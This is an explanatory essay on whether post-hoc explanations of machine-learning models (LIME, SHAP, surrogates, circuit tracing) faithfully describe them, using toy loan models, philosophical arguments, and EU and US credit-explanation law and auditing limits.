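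Those figures depend on how well the generator isolates the finding. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, and the six findings used in the main test were present in 89% to 99% of the images that should have shown them. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show most other conditions, and in 92% of those edited to show fluid in the lungs, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in these images was often right. The edits may also contain changes that people can't see, which would make the images off-data inputs. Cooke and colleagues found further support by training a new model on both real and edited X-rays. The new model relied much less on unrelated findings and was more accurate on outside data for five of the six conditions, although it tended to miss one disease when another was present.

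The direct test still requires a suspected cue, and an explanation can suggest one. An analyst without a suspected cue can check accuracy on data from another source, where the cue is unlikely to predict the answer in the same way. For the cat and dog networks, the fall in accuracy from 0.92 to 0.79 revealed the problem without any map. But the fall didn't identify the watermark as the cause, and the check requires labeled images from the new source.

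## Does fitting a model's behaviour reveal how it works?

A fit to a model's inputs and outputs can correctly describe what the model does, but it can't identify the computation that produces the outputs, because different computations can produce the same outputs. Critics conclude that such fits shouldn't count as explanations. Defenders reply that many users only need to know how the model behaves, and that good explanations in every science leave things out.

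### Three loan models

Suppose again that postcode always matches high income in the lender's records. Three models could have produced the scores in those records:

- Model A computes 0.2 + 0.6 × I × D, the toy lender's usual formula.
- Model B computes 0.2 + 0.6 × P × D, with postcode in place of income.
- Model C is a table with one row for each of the eight possible applicants. It finds the applicant's row and returns the score written there, which is always the same as A's.

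| High income (I) | Low debt (D) | In the district (P) | In the records? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

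A and B differ only on two inputs that don't appear in the data, so an analyst has to run both on those inputs to tell them apart. The difference would matter if the district's main employer closed, because B would keep approving people there after they lost their high incomes.

A and C agree on all eight inputs, so any method that uses only outputs will give both the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The explanation "High income and low debt together add 0.6, and postcode has no effect" is behaviourally faithful to both models. It is mechanistically faithful only to A, because C does no multiplication and needs the postcode to find the right row.

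This difference affects no applicant until someone changes the model. If the lender cuts the bonus from 0.6 to 0.5, a programmer has to edit one number in A but two rows in C. Editing only the row that occurs in the records would leave high earners outside the district with a better score than those inside it. If the lender adds a middle income level, I = 0.5, A gives an applicant with that income and low debt a score of 0.5, while C has no row for that income.

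The size of a model rules out some computations. With thirty yes/no features, a table like C would need more than a billion rows. A network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers holds 32 million bits, so it can't store even a separate yes or no for every row. Many other computations could still produce its outputs.

### Rudin's argument

The best-known case against post-hoc explanation comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Cynthia Rudin, who also co-wrote the reconstruction of COMPAS, argues in three steps:

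1. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model. Nobody would then need the original, which would have been interpretable all along.
2. An explanation of a real black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it or the model.
3. Even an almost perfect imitation may use completely different features from the original.

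Rudin considers the third problem more important than the second. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so an imitation of such a model could match most of its outputs with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That rule would misstate what the model computes. She makes this objection to ProPublica's regression on COMPAS scores.

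Models A and B show that the third step is correct. B's output matches A's on every record, but an analyst who used B to explain A would wrongly tell applicants that their postcode had affected A's decision.

The first two steps apply to a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but not to every true statement about a model. "Postcode never affects the score" is correct for A on every input, although it is far from a complete description of A. "You would have been approved with low debt" is a complete and correct claim if one run of the model confirms it. An analyst can also check whether a surrogate agrees with the model for a particular applicant by running both, though agreement wouldn't show that they use the same features.

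The first step also treats models with the same outputs as the same model. A is a short, exact account of C's outputs, but C doesn't contain A's formula. With thirty features, C would be a table too large to read, while A could still be a single line. Rudin's practical conclusion would still hold, because the lender could replace the table with the formula.

Rudin suggests calling fitted approximations "summaries of predictions," "summary statistics" or "trends" rather than explanations, since they show how a model's predictions are related to its features. These names would fit LIME and SHAP results fairly well, and might discourage readers from assuming that a list of weights shows how the model reached its prediction.

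She also objects to explanations that are accurate but leave out too much. In one example, a map of the image regions a network relied on looks almost the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The map shows which part of the picture mattered but not what the network did with it. Researchers often show only the map for the correct answer, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong answer would look just as convincing.

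### Using a readable model instead

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends glass-box models. She argues that they are often no less accurate than other models on tables of meaningful features, such as credit or criminal records, though many people assume they must be. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed data set differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because the team could find faults in the data, correct them and train again. She also reports that a model with three if-then rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

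A glass-box model would settle the question about A and B, since anyone who read B would see that it uses postcode. But training could still produce B, and the lender would then have to notice the postcode and know that it was a poor basis for a loan decision.

Rudin writes that she has never encountered a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. But her examples come from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data often consist of meaningful features. She accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, and argues that researchers can make parts of vision models interpretable without losing accuracy.

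Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, also prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. But they add that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern models, including large language models. They say post-hoc methods, in which they include studies of a model's internals, are then often the only tools for understanding such models. The case for replacing a black box is therefore strong for a lender but much weaker for the developer of a language model. The lack of an alternative still doesn't make an explanation faithful, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that even a faithful one may be too coarse to give any insight.

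### Can a false model give real understanding?

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends methods such as LIME against what he calls the rationalization objection. Babic and colleagues had called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold", because users come away with a false impression that they understand the model. Fleisher sets out the objection as follows:

- The explanation computes a different function from the model.
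- The explanation sometimes gives different outputs from the model.
- An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide significant understanding.

He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules never interacted. They do, and a more complicated equation that accounts for this is more accurate, but a student who learns the simpler law still understands something real about gases. Biologists have modelled food-sharing among vampire bats as a game between pairs of animals in an infinite, asexual population. No such population exists, but the model helps explain how sharing could evolve.

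Scientists call deliberate falsehoods like these idealisations. Fleisher argues that they can make a model simple enough to understand, draw attention to what makes no difference, and isolate one causal pattern from many others. He finds all three benefits in LIME. Its linear equation is simple, it greys out the parts of an image that hardly affect the answer, and it picks out the features that changed the output being explained.

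Fleisher calls something a cause if changing it while leaving everything else alone would change the result. So income is a cause of C's score and postcode isn't, just as for A. An analyst who changes inputs one at a time can therefore discover real causes of a model's outputs without learning anything about its internal computation. Part of the dispute with Rudin is whether an explanation should describe those causes or that computation.

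The comparison with the gas law has a weakness. Physicists know that the law is accurate at low pressure and high temperature, and they use other equations elsewhere. A person reading LIME's weights seldom knows how far from the input the linear fit holds, although the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed would supply some of these limits.

LIME-like methods can also highlight the wrong feature. Suppose an analyst fits a sparse linear surrogate to model B using only the records, where the columns for income and postcode are identical. The surrogate may keep income and drop postcode, which marks the feature B uses as irrelevant. Fleisher's defence doesn't cover this case. He writes that a model must already be successful for its falsehoods to count as idealisations, and that a lender who gives an applicant a reason must give the one that drove the decision.

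### Separating idealisations from deceptions

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone isn't the problem but asks how to tell a harmless distortion from a harmful one. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled nitrogen pollution from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, and pollution from farms as spreading much further. This saved computation but put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later removed. Unlike the gas law, which ignores something that hardly affects its predictions, the nitrogen model distorted the comparison people wanted to make.

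If explanation methods aim to distort only what makes no difference, Sullivan suggests that researchers could test them with rules such as these:

- Map: the explanation gives the same output as the model on every input.
- Elimination: removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the model's decision unchanged.
- Prob: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

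The lender approves scores above 0.5. Suppose an analyst uses A's formula to explain why an applicant with I = D = P = 1 was approved, and so calls postcode irrelevant. The analyst removes postcode by setting it to 0.

| Model that made the decision | Map, on the records | Map, on all eight inputs | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| B | Passes | Fails on two inputs | Fails, because the score falls to 0.2 |
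| C | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Elimination exposes the wrong explanation of B with a single query, while a map test limited to the records misses it. Neither rule distinguishes A from C. Sullivan notes that even a perfect map may not be enough, because users usually want the model's reasons, not just another model with the same predictions.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP are prone to fail as idealisations. In a 2019 study that she cites, the best explanation method matched the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Her evidence on elimination is less direct, because she knew of no experiment that tested it and relied on studies in which people had manipulated explanations or small changes to the input had altered them. The sufficiency measure used in faithfulness tests comes close to testing elimination, but it removes all the unselected features at once,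 while elimination requires the decision to survive the removal of every subset of them. An explanation may satisfy the rule for one applicant and break it for the next, so her evidence shows that LIME explanations risk failing, not that they all fail.

Counterfactual explanations are also selective, even though each one reports a real output of the model. A lender that shows applicants only the changes they can make would never mention age, however much it affected the decision. Such explanations might suit someone who wants a loan but not someone who suspects discrimination. Sullivan therefore wants researchers to state an explanation's purpose before they judge it.

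She also wants them to check that users know the explanation is an idealisation. Physicists who use the ideal gas law know that gas molecules interact, but an applicant who receives three weights has no reason to suspect that the model isn't a weighted sum.

### Does looking inside settle the matter?

Reading the code of the three loan programs would immediately show which was which. A trained network is harder to understand, because someone who can see every number in it still has to summarise what the numbers do, and several summaries may fit.

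Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the summaries that fit very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "either input is 1, but not both" or "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse".

The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else is deleted. They found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matched the unit's activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

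They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for groups of units that could be carrying out the steps. A group counted as a perfect match only if it responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. The search found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so even this stricter test couldn't establish which algorithm the network used.

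Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from recipes. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with a recipe. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

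These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. The networks were also tiny, and most performed very simple tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Models with richer behaviour may therefore have fewer competing explanations, but the researchers point out that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models must show that it does.

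The deletion test shares two problems with probing from outside. It accepts any circuit whose outputs match the network's, so different circuits can pass for the same reason that A and C match. It also removes the rest of the network, so the circuit runs under conditions that never occur in normal use, much as a model does on off-data inputs.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, use different formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. But someone who wants to know which computation a network performs can't rely on a test that thousands of incompatible explanations pass.

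Researchers can't list every circuit in a large language model, and some of their methods also use surrogates. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a way to graph the steps that lead a language model to an output. The researchers trace these steps in a "replacement model" rather than in the original. They build it by replacing some of the original's layers with a more interpretable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, which they train to approximate what those layers compute.

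The replacement's predictions can differ from the original model's. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, the version with the largest transcoder has the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. That is far above chance, because a language model chooses among thousands of tokens.

To analyse a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so the corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt. An analyst could do the same for the toy lender's linear surrogate, which gives 0.65 to an applicant who scores 0.8. Adding an "error" of 0.15 corrects the total but doesn't explain where the 0.15 came from. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs reveal a model's internal steps only "(partially)".

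A replacement model is still more tightly constrained than a LIME surrogate, because its component has to match what happens inside the original model as well as the final output. Access to internals can rule out computations that no query could, but so far more than one account of how the model works still fits the evidence.

### From the model to the world

Many people explain a model to learn about the world. Understanding patterns in data was one of the two most common aims in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey. People usually infer that if a model predicts well and an explanation describes the model correctly, the explanation must also describe whatever the model predicts.

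Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect results on checks of reliability and faithfulness can't show that a model works the same way as the world. Reliability checks compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness checks compare the explanation with the model, but neither examines how the world produces those outcomes. The same applies to circuits, which are also descriptions of the model.

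The first of three cases supporting the argument is a study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Attribution maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish a patient's left side from the right. The maps were correct, since swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output much more than swapping random patches. But the markers predicted the diagnosis only because positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Recognising the markers as spurious required knowledge of radiology that the maps didn't contain.

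In the second case, the misleading cue holds wherever anyone can test. In both of DeGrave and colleagues' data sets, the patient's position was related to the diagnosis. If that relationship held in every hospital, a network that detected the patient's position would make the same predictions as one that detected the disease, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. Researchers would need an image of someone who is ill but positioned like a healthy person, which they would have to create by editing an image or find in a ward that positions everyone the same way. Models A and B pose the same problem if the lender wants to know whether income or postcode determines who repays a loan.

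The third case is a model that matches the world on every possible input but produces its outputs by different internal steps, as C does with A. Oh and Jin conclude that explaining such a model still can't justify claims about how the world is organised, including claims about what would happen if something changed. That seems too strong, because if "every possible input" includes situations that people bring about deliberately, the model correctly predicts what would happen to repayments if incomes alone rose. That would be knowledge about the world, even if the mechanism remained hidden. Nobody can confirm such complete agreement from records, so scientists usually face the second case.

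Researchers could try to avoid this difficulty by allowing only models whose structure fits a causal theory of the subject. Oh and Jin reply that the researchers would then be assuming the theory, not discovering it. They accept a more modest use, in which an explanation suggests how the world might work and other evidence supports or tests the suggestion. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes the more optimistic argument that these methods can provide justified scientific understanding even though they describe models imperfectly.

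Published research often goes beyond explaining the model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data. They typically claimed that a feature had a positive effect on the outcome, mattered more than another feature, or was among the most important. One paper treated SHAP values as evidence of what satisfies hotel guests and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

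Ragodos and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features, so they knew each feature's true effect. They checked whether the explanations matched the true effects in sign, in ranking and in which features were most important. Both methods typically failed, even on the signs, and did worse as the number of features increased. This happened even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. The researchers had also turned off LIME's division of features into quartiles, a change that should have helped it.

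Much of this failure arises for SHAP because its values compare each person with the average. Suppose each extra £1,000 of income raises the probability of repayment by 1 percentage point, and the average income is £30,000. If a model has learned this rule exactly, the interventional SHAP value of income is +0.10 for someone who earns £40,000 and −0.10 for someone who earns £20,000. A researcher who takes the second value to mean that income reduces repayment has the effect backwards. If incomes are spread symmetrically around the average, this misreading would give the wrong direction for half the people in the data.

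Ragodos and colleagues found that dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average helps. In the example, this gives the true effect, 0.01 per £1,000, for both people. But the correction magnifies errors when the feature is close to its average. For an income of £30,100, an error of 0.005 in the SHAP value changes the estimated effect by 0.05 per £1,000, five times the true effect. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also helped, as did increasing some of LIME's settings, but combining SHAP with LIME for a single model did not.

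None of these measures removed the problem, and even a correct effect in this sense describes an association that may not be causal. Ragodos and colleagues therefore recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses about data, never to confirm them. A researcher who finds that a repayment model relies on postcode could look for people whose postcode and income don't match, and see which of them repay.

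## Can regulators and affected people rely on explanations supplied by a model's owner?

A researcher who doubts an explanation can run the model again, but a rejected loan applicant usually has only the lender's explanation. Laws in the EU and the United States require lenders to supply one, but they don't require LIME, SHAP or any other particular method. The lender therefore chooses the method, and the lender benefits if the applicant doesn't dispute the decision.

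### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had given her false information, which showed her credit standing as very good.

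The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

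An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that, to verify the explanation, CK needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court didn't adopt these requirements.

The judgment doesn't mention LIME or SHAP. The explanation it suggests resembles a counterfactual, such as "You would have got the contract with €2,000 less debt." SHAP values don't provide this, because they don't necessarily show how changing an input would change the decision. LIME's coefficients describe a surrogate model, not the procedure "actually applied". Neither output would clearly meet the judgment's standard by itself.

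Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes based on a model's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people can obtain a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must have a use listed as high-risk. The leasing association Leaseurope notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right applies only where no other EU law provides it, so an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited impact alongside the GDPR.

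It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed many of the Act's duties. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general start date remained August 2026, while the requirements for the listed high-risk systems moved to 2 December 2027. The delay applies to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

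A SHAP output could supply at most the "main elements" that Article 86 requires, because it can't show whether staff may overrule the score. Günther and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" that local post-hoc methods in their current form could be appropriate under the Act, because the explanations would need additional information. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer federation BEUC, states that Article 86 explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

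### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle a rejected applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, and saying that the score was too low isn't enough. The regulation's official commentary accepts more than one way of selecting these reasons from a scoring system. A lender may report the features on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.

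If the score is a weighted sum, these shortfalls are SHAP values computed with interventional removal and two baselines. A lender could therefore use SHAP to meet the duty for such a model. LIME's coefficients don't measure a shortfall from either average, so a lender using them would have to show that they lead to substantially similar reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The bureau cautioned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The circular is guidance, so the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on it.

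### Two main reasons for one refusal

The two averages can give the same applicant different main reasons. Suppose that a lender's score is

20 + (income / $1,000) − 2 × (debt / $1,000)

and that the lender approves scores of 50 or more. An applicant with an income of $34,000 and a recorded debt of $12,000 scores 30.

| | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | $50,000 | $41,000 |
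| Average debt | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Average score | 50 | 51 |
| Attribution of the applicant's income | −16 | −7 |
| Attribution of the applicant's debt | −4 | −14 |
| Main reason for refusal | Low income | High debt |

Both columns contain exact SHAP values, and the US commentary accepts both comparisons.

Suppose $10,000 of the recorded debt is a loan the applicant has already repaid. With the correct figure, the score would be 50 and the lender would have approved the application. An applicant told "high debt" has a reason to check that entry, but may never look at it if told "low income" instead. The lender could report both features here, but a real model may have dozens, so the baseline can determine which ones the applicant hears about.

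### When the owner and the applicant want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for the law's purposes. When developers debug a model, everyone involved wants the most informative explanation. But a bank that refuses a loan has an incentive to make the decision look incontestable, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge it.

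A false explanation doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the owner can pick the most convenient of many plausible explanations and an outsider can't prove the choice wrong.

A model's owner can choose among explanation methods, which often disagree, and among the results of a single method. On German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with a common black-box model. The owner also chooses the model. On diabetes records, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. On breast-cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of a model trained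 on random labels. That comparison was visual, so there may be differences a reader can't see.

Researchers have also shown that an owner can give a discriminating model harmless-looking explanations, as Günther and colleagues note.

In the example, $10,000 less debt would have led to approval, so the claim that no true reason exists is too strong. But a lender that can choose which true statement to report can leave this one out. The Court's later requirement to explain what was "actually applied" rules out an invented explanation, but the lender can still choose between "low income" and "high debt", because both describe the formula it used.

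### What an auditor can check from decisions and explanations

Applicants could pool the explanations they receive and check them against the lender's decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many explanations they would need. The paper assumes an auditor who sees the data, decision and explanation for each person in a random sample, but can't run the model on inputs they choose.

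Each explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions there. For example, the lender might tell the applicant that it rejects everyone with an income of $30,000 to $36,000 and a debt of $11,000 to $13,000. The auditor looks for other people in that region and counts how many the lender approved. An explanation fails if its rule is wrong for at least a fraction γ of the people in its region. The auditor wants to know what proportion of all explanations fail.

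The number of people required depends mainly on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this many are enough:

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

Here ε₂ is the permitted error in the proportion of failed explanations, and ε₁ sets how precisely the auditor must apply the threshold γ. They also proved that no auditor can do much better in the worst case. If the sample is much smaller than 1/λ, then for any auditor, even one that combines weak evidence from many regions, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time.

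In a sample of 10,000 people, about 100 will fall in a region that covers 1% of the population, which is enough for a rough check. If the region covers only one person in a million, the sample will almost always include nobody in it except the person the explanation is for.

Explanations of models with many features can have much smaller regions than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. At a point on the outer sphere, a linear rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that maximum is less than one person in a billion. Real data may be easier to explain, and they accept that anchors for tables with few features can be auditable.

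Their results don't cover SHAP, because SHAP values come without a region or a rule, which also makes them harder to check. An auditor who knows the average output can confirm that the values add up to the right total, but many false sets of values would too.

Passing the audit is only a minimum requirement. The lender's rule about incomes and debts is correct for everyone in the region it covers, but the applicant can't learn from it that correcting the debt would have led to approval.

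### Letting examiners query the model

An auditor who can choose inputs can test the model on made-up but realistic applicants from inside the region, instead of waiting for real ones to appear there. Testing 29 such applicants gives a 95% chance of catching a rule that is wrong for 10% of realistic applicants in the region.

Bordt and colleagues go further and advise an examiner with this access to ignore the owner's explanations. The examiner can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data the owner didn't select. However, *XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed. It leaves incorrect explanations to future work, though, and an auditor who distrusts the owner has to expect them.

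Access requires the owner to give up some secrecy and the examiner to have enough skilled staff. The examiner must also make sure the model it queries is the one making the decisions. Bordt and colleagues warn that even with the source code and training data, examining a system built by a large team might be very difficult or impossible. EU data protection regulators already have the power to demand all the information they need for their work, but rejected applicants do not.

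### Prescribing the explanation or the model

A regulator could prescribe the method, the baseline and the settings. If US lenders had to compare applicants with those who only just passed, the lender in the example would have to report high debt as the main reason. The regulator could choose what to prescribe by deciding which question applicants most need answered, even if, as Bordt and colleagues object, there is no objective ground for preferring one explanation to another. But one prescribed question won't suit every purpose, since someone who suspects discrimination needs a different answer from someone who wants to reapply. The lender would also still choose the model and its training data, both of which can change the explanation.

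Günther and colleagues propose guarantees that state the region where an explanation holds, which would help auditors as well as applicants. A wider region contains more people, so an auditor needs fewer records to test the guarantee. If the lender guarantees that its rule has no exceptions, a single exception disproves it. But the owner has to calculate the region, and a complicated model may allow only a tiny one. The owner might then have to switch to a simpler model to offer a useful guarantee.

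Bordt and colleagues conclude that if a law demands a strong form of explainability, owners can't use black boxes. They expect glass-box models to be harder to misrepresent, although they knew of no research testing this when the parties' interests conflict. They also warn that excluding black boxes may hold back innovation.

A glass-box model also doesn't protect an applicant who can't see it, and an owner can keep even a simple formula secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. The lender's formula has only two weights, yet the lender could choose which of two reasons to give as the main one. An applicant who had the formula could quickly calculate that removing the repaid loan would raise the score to 50.
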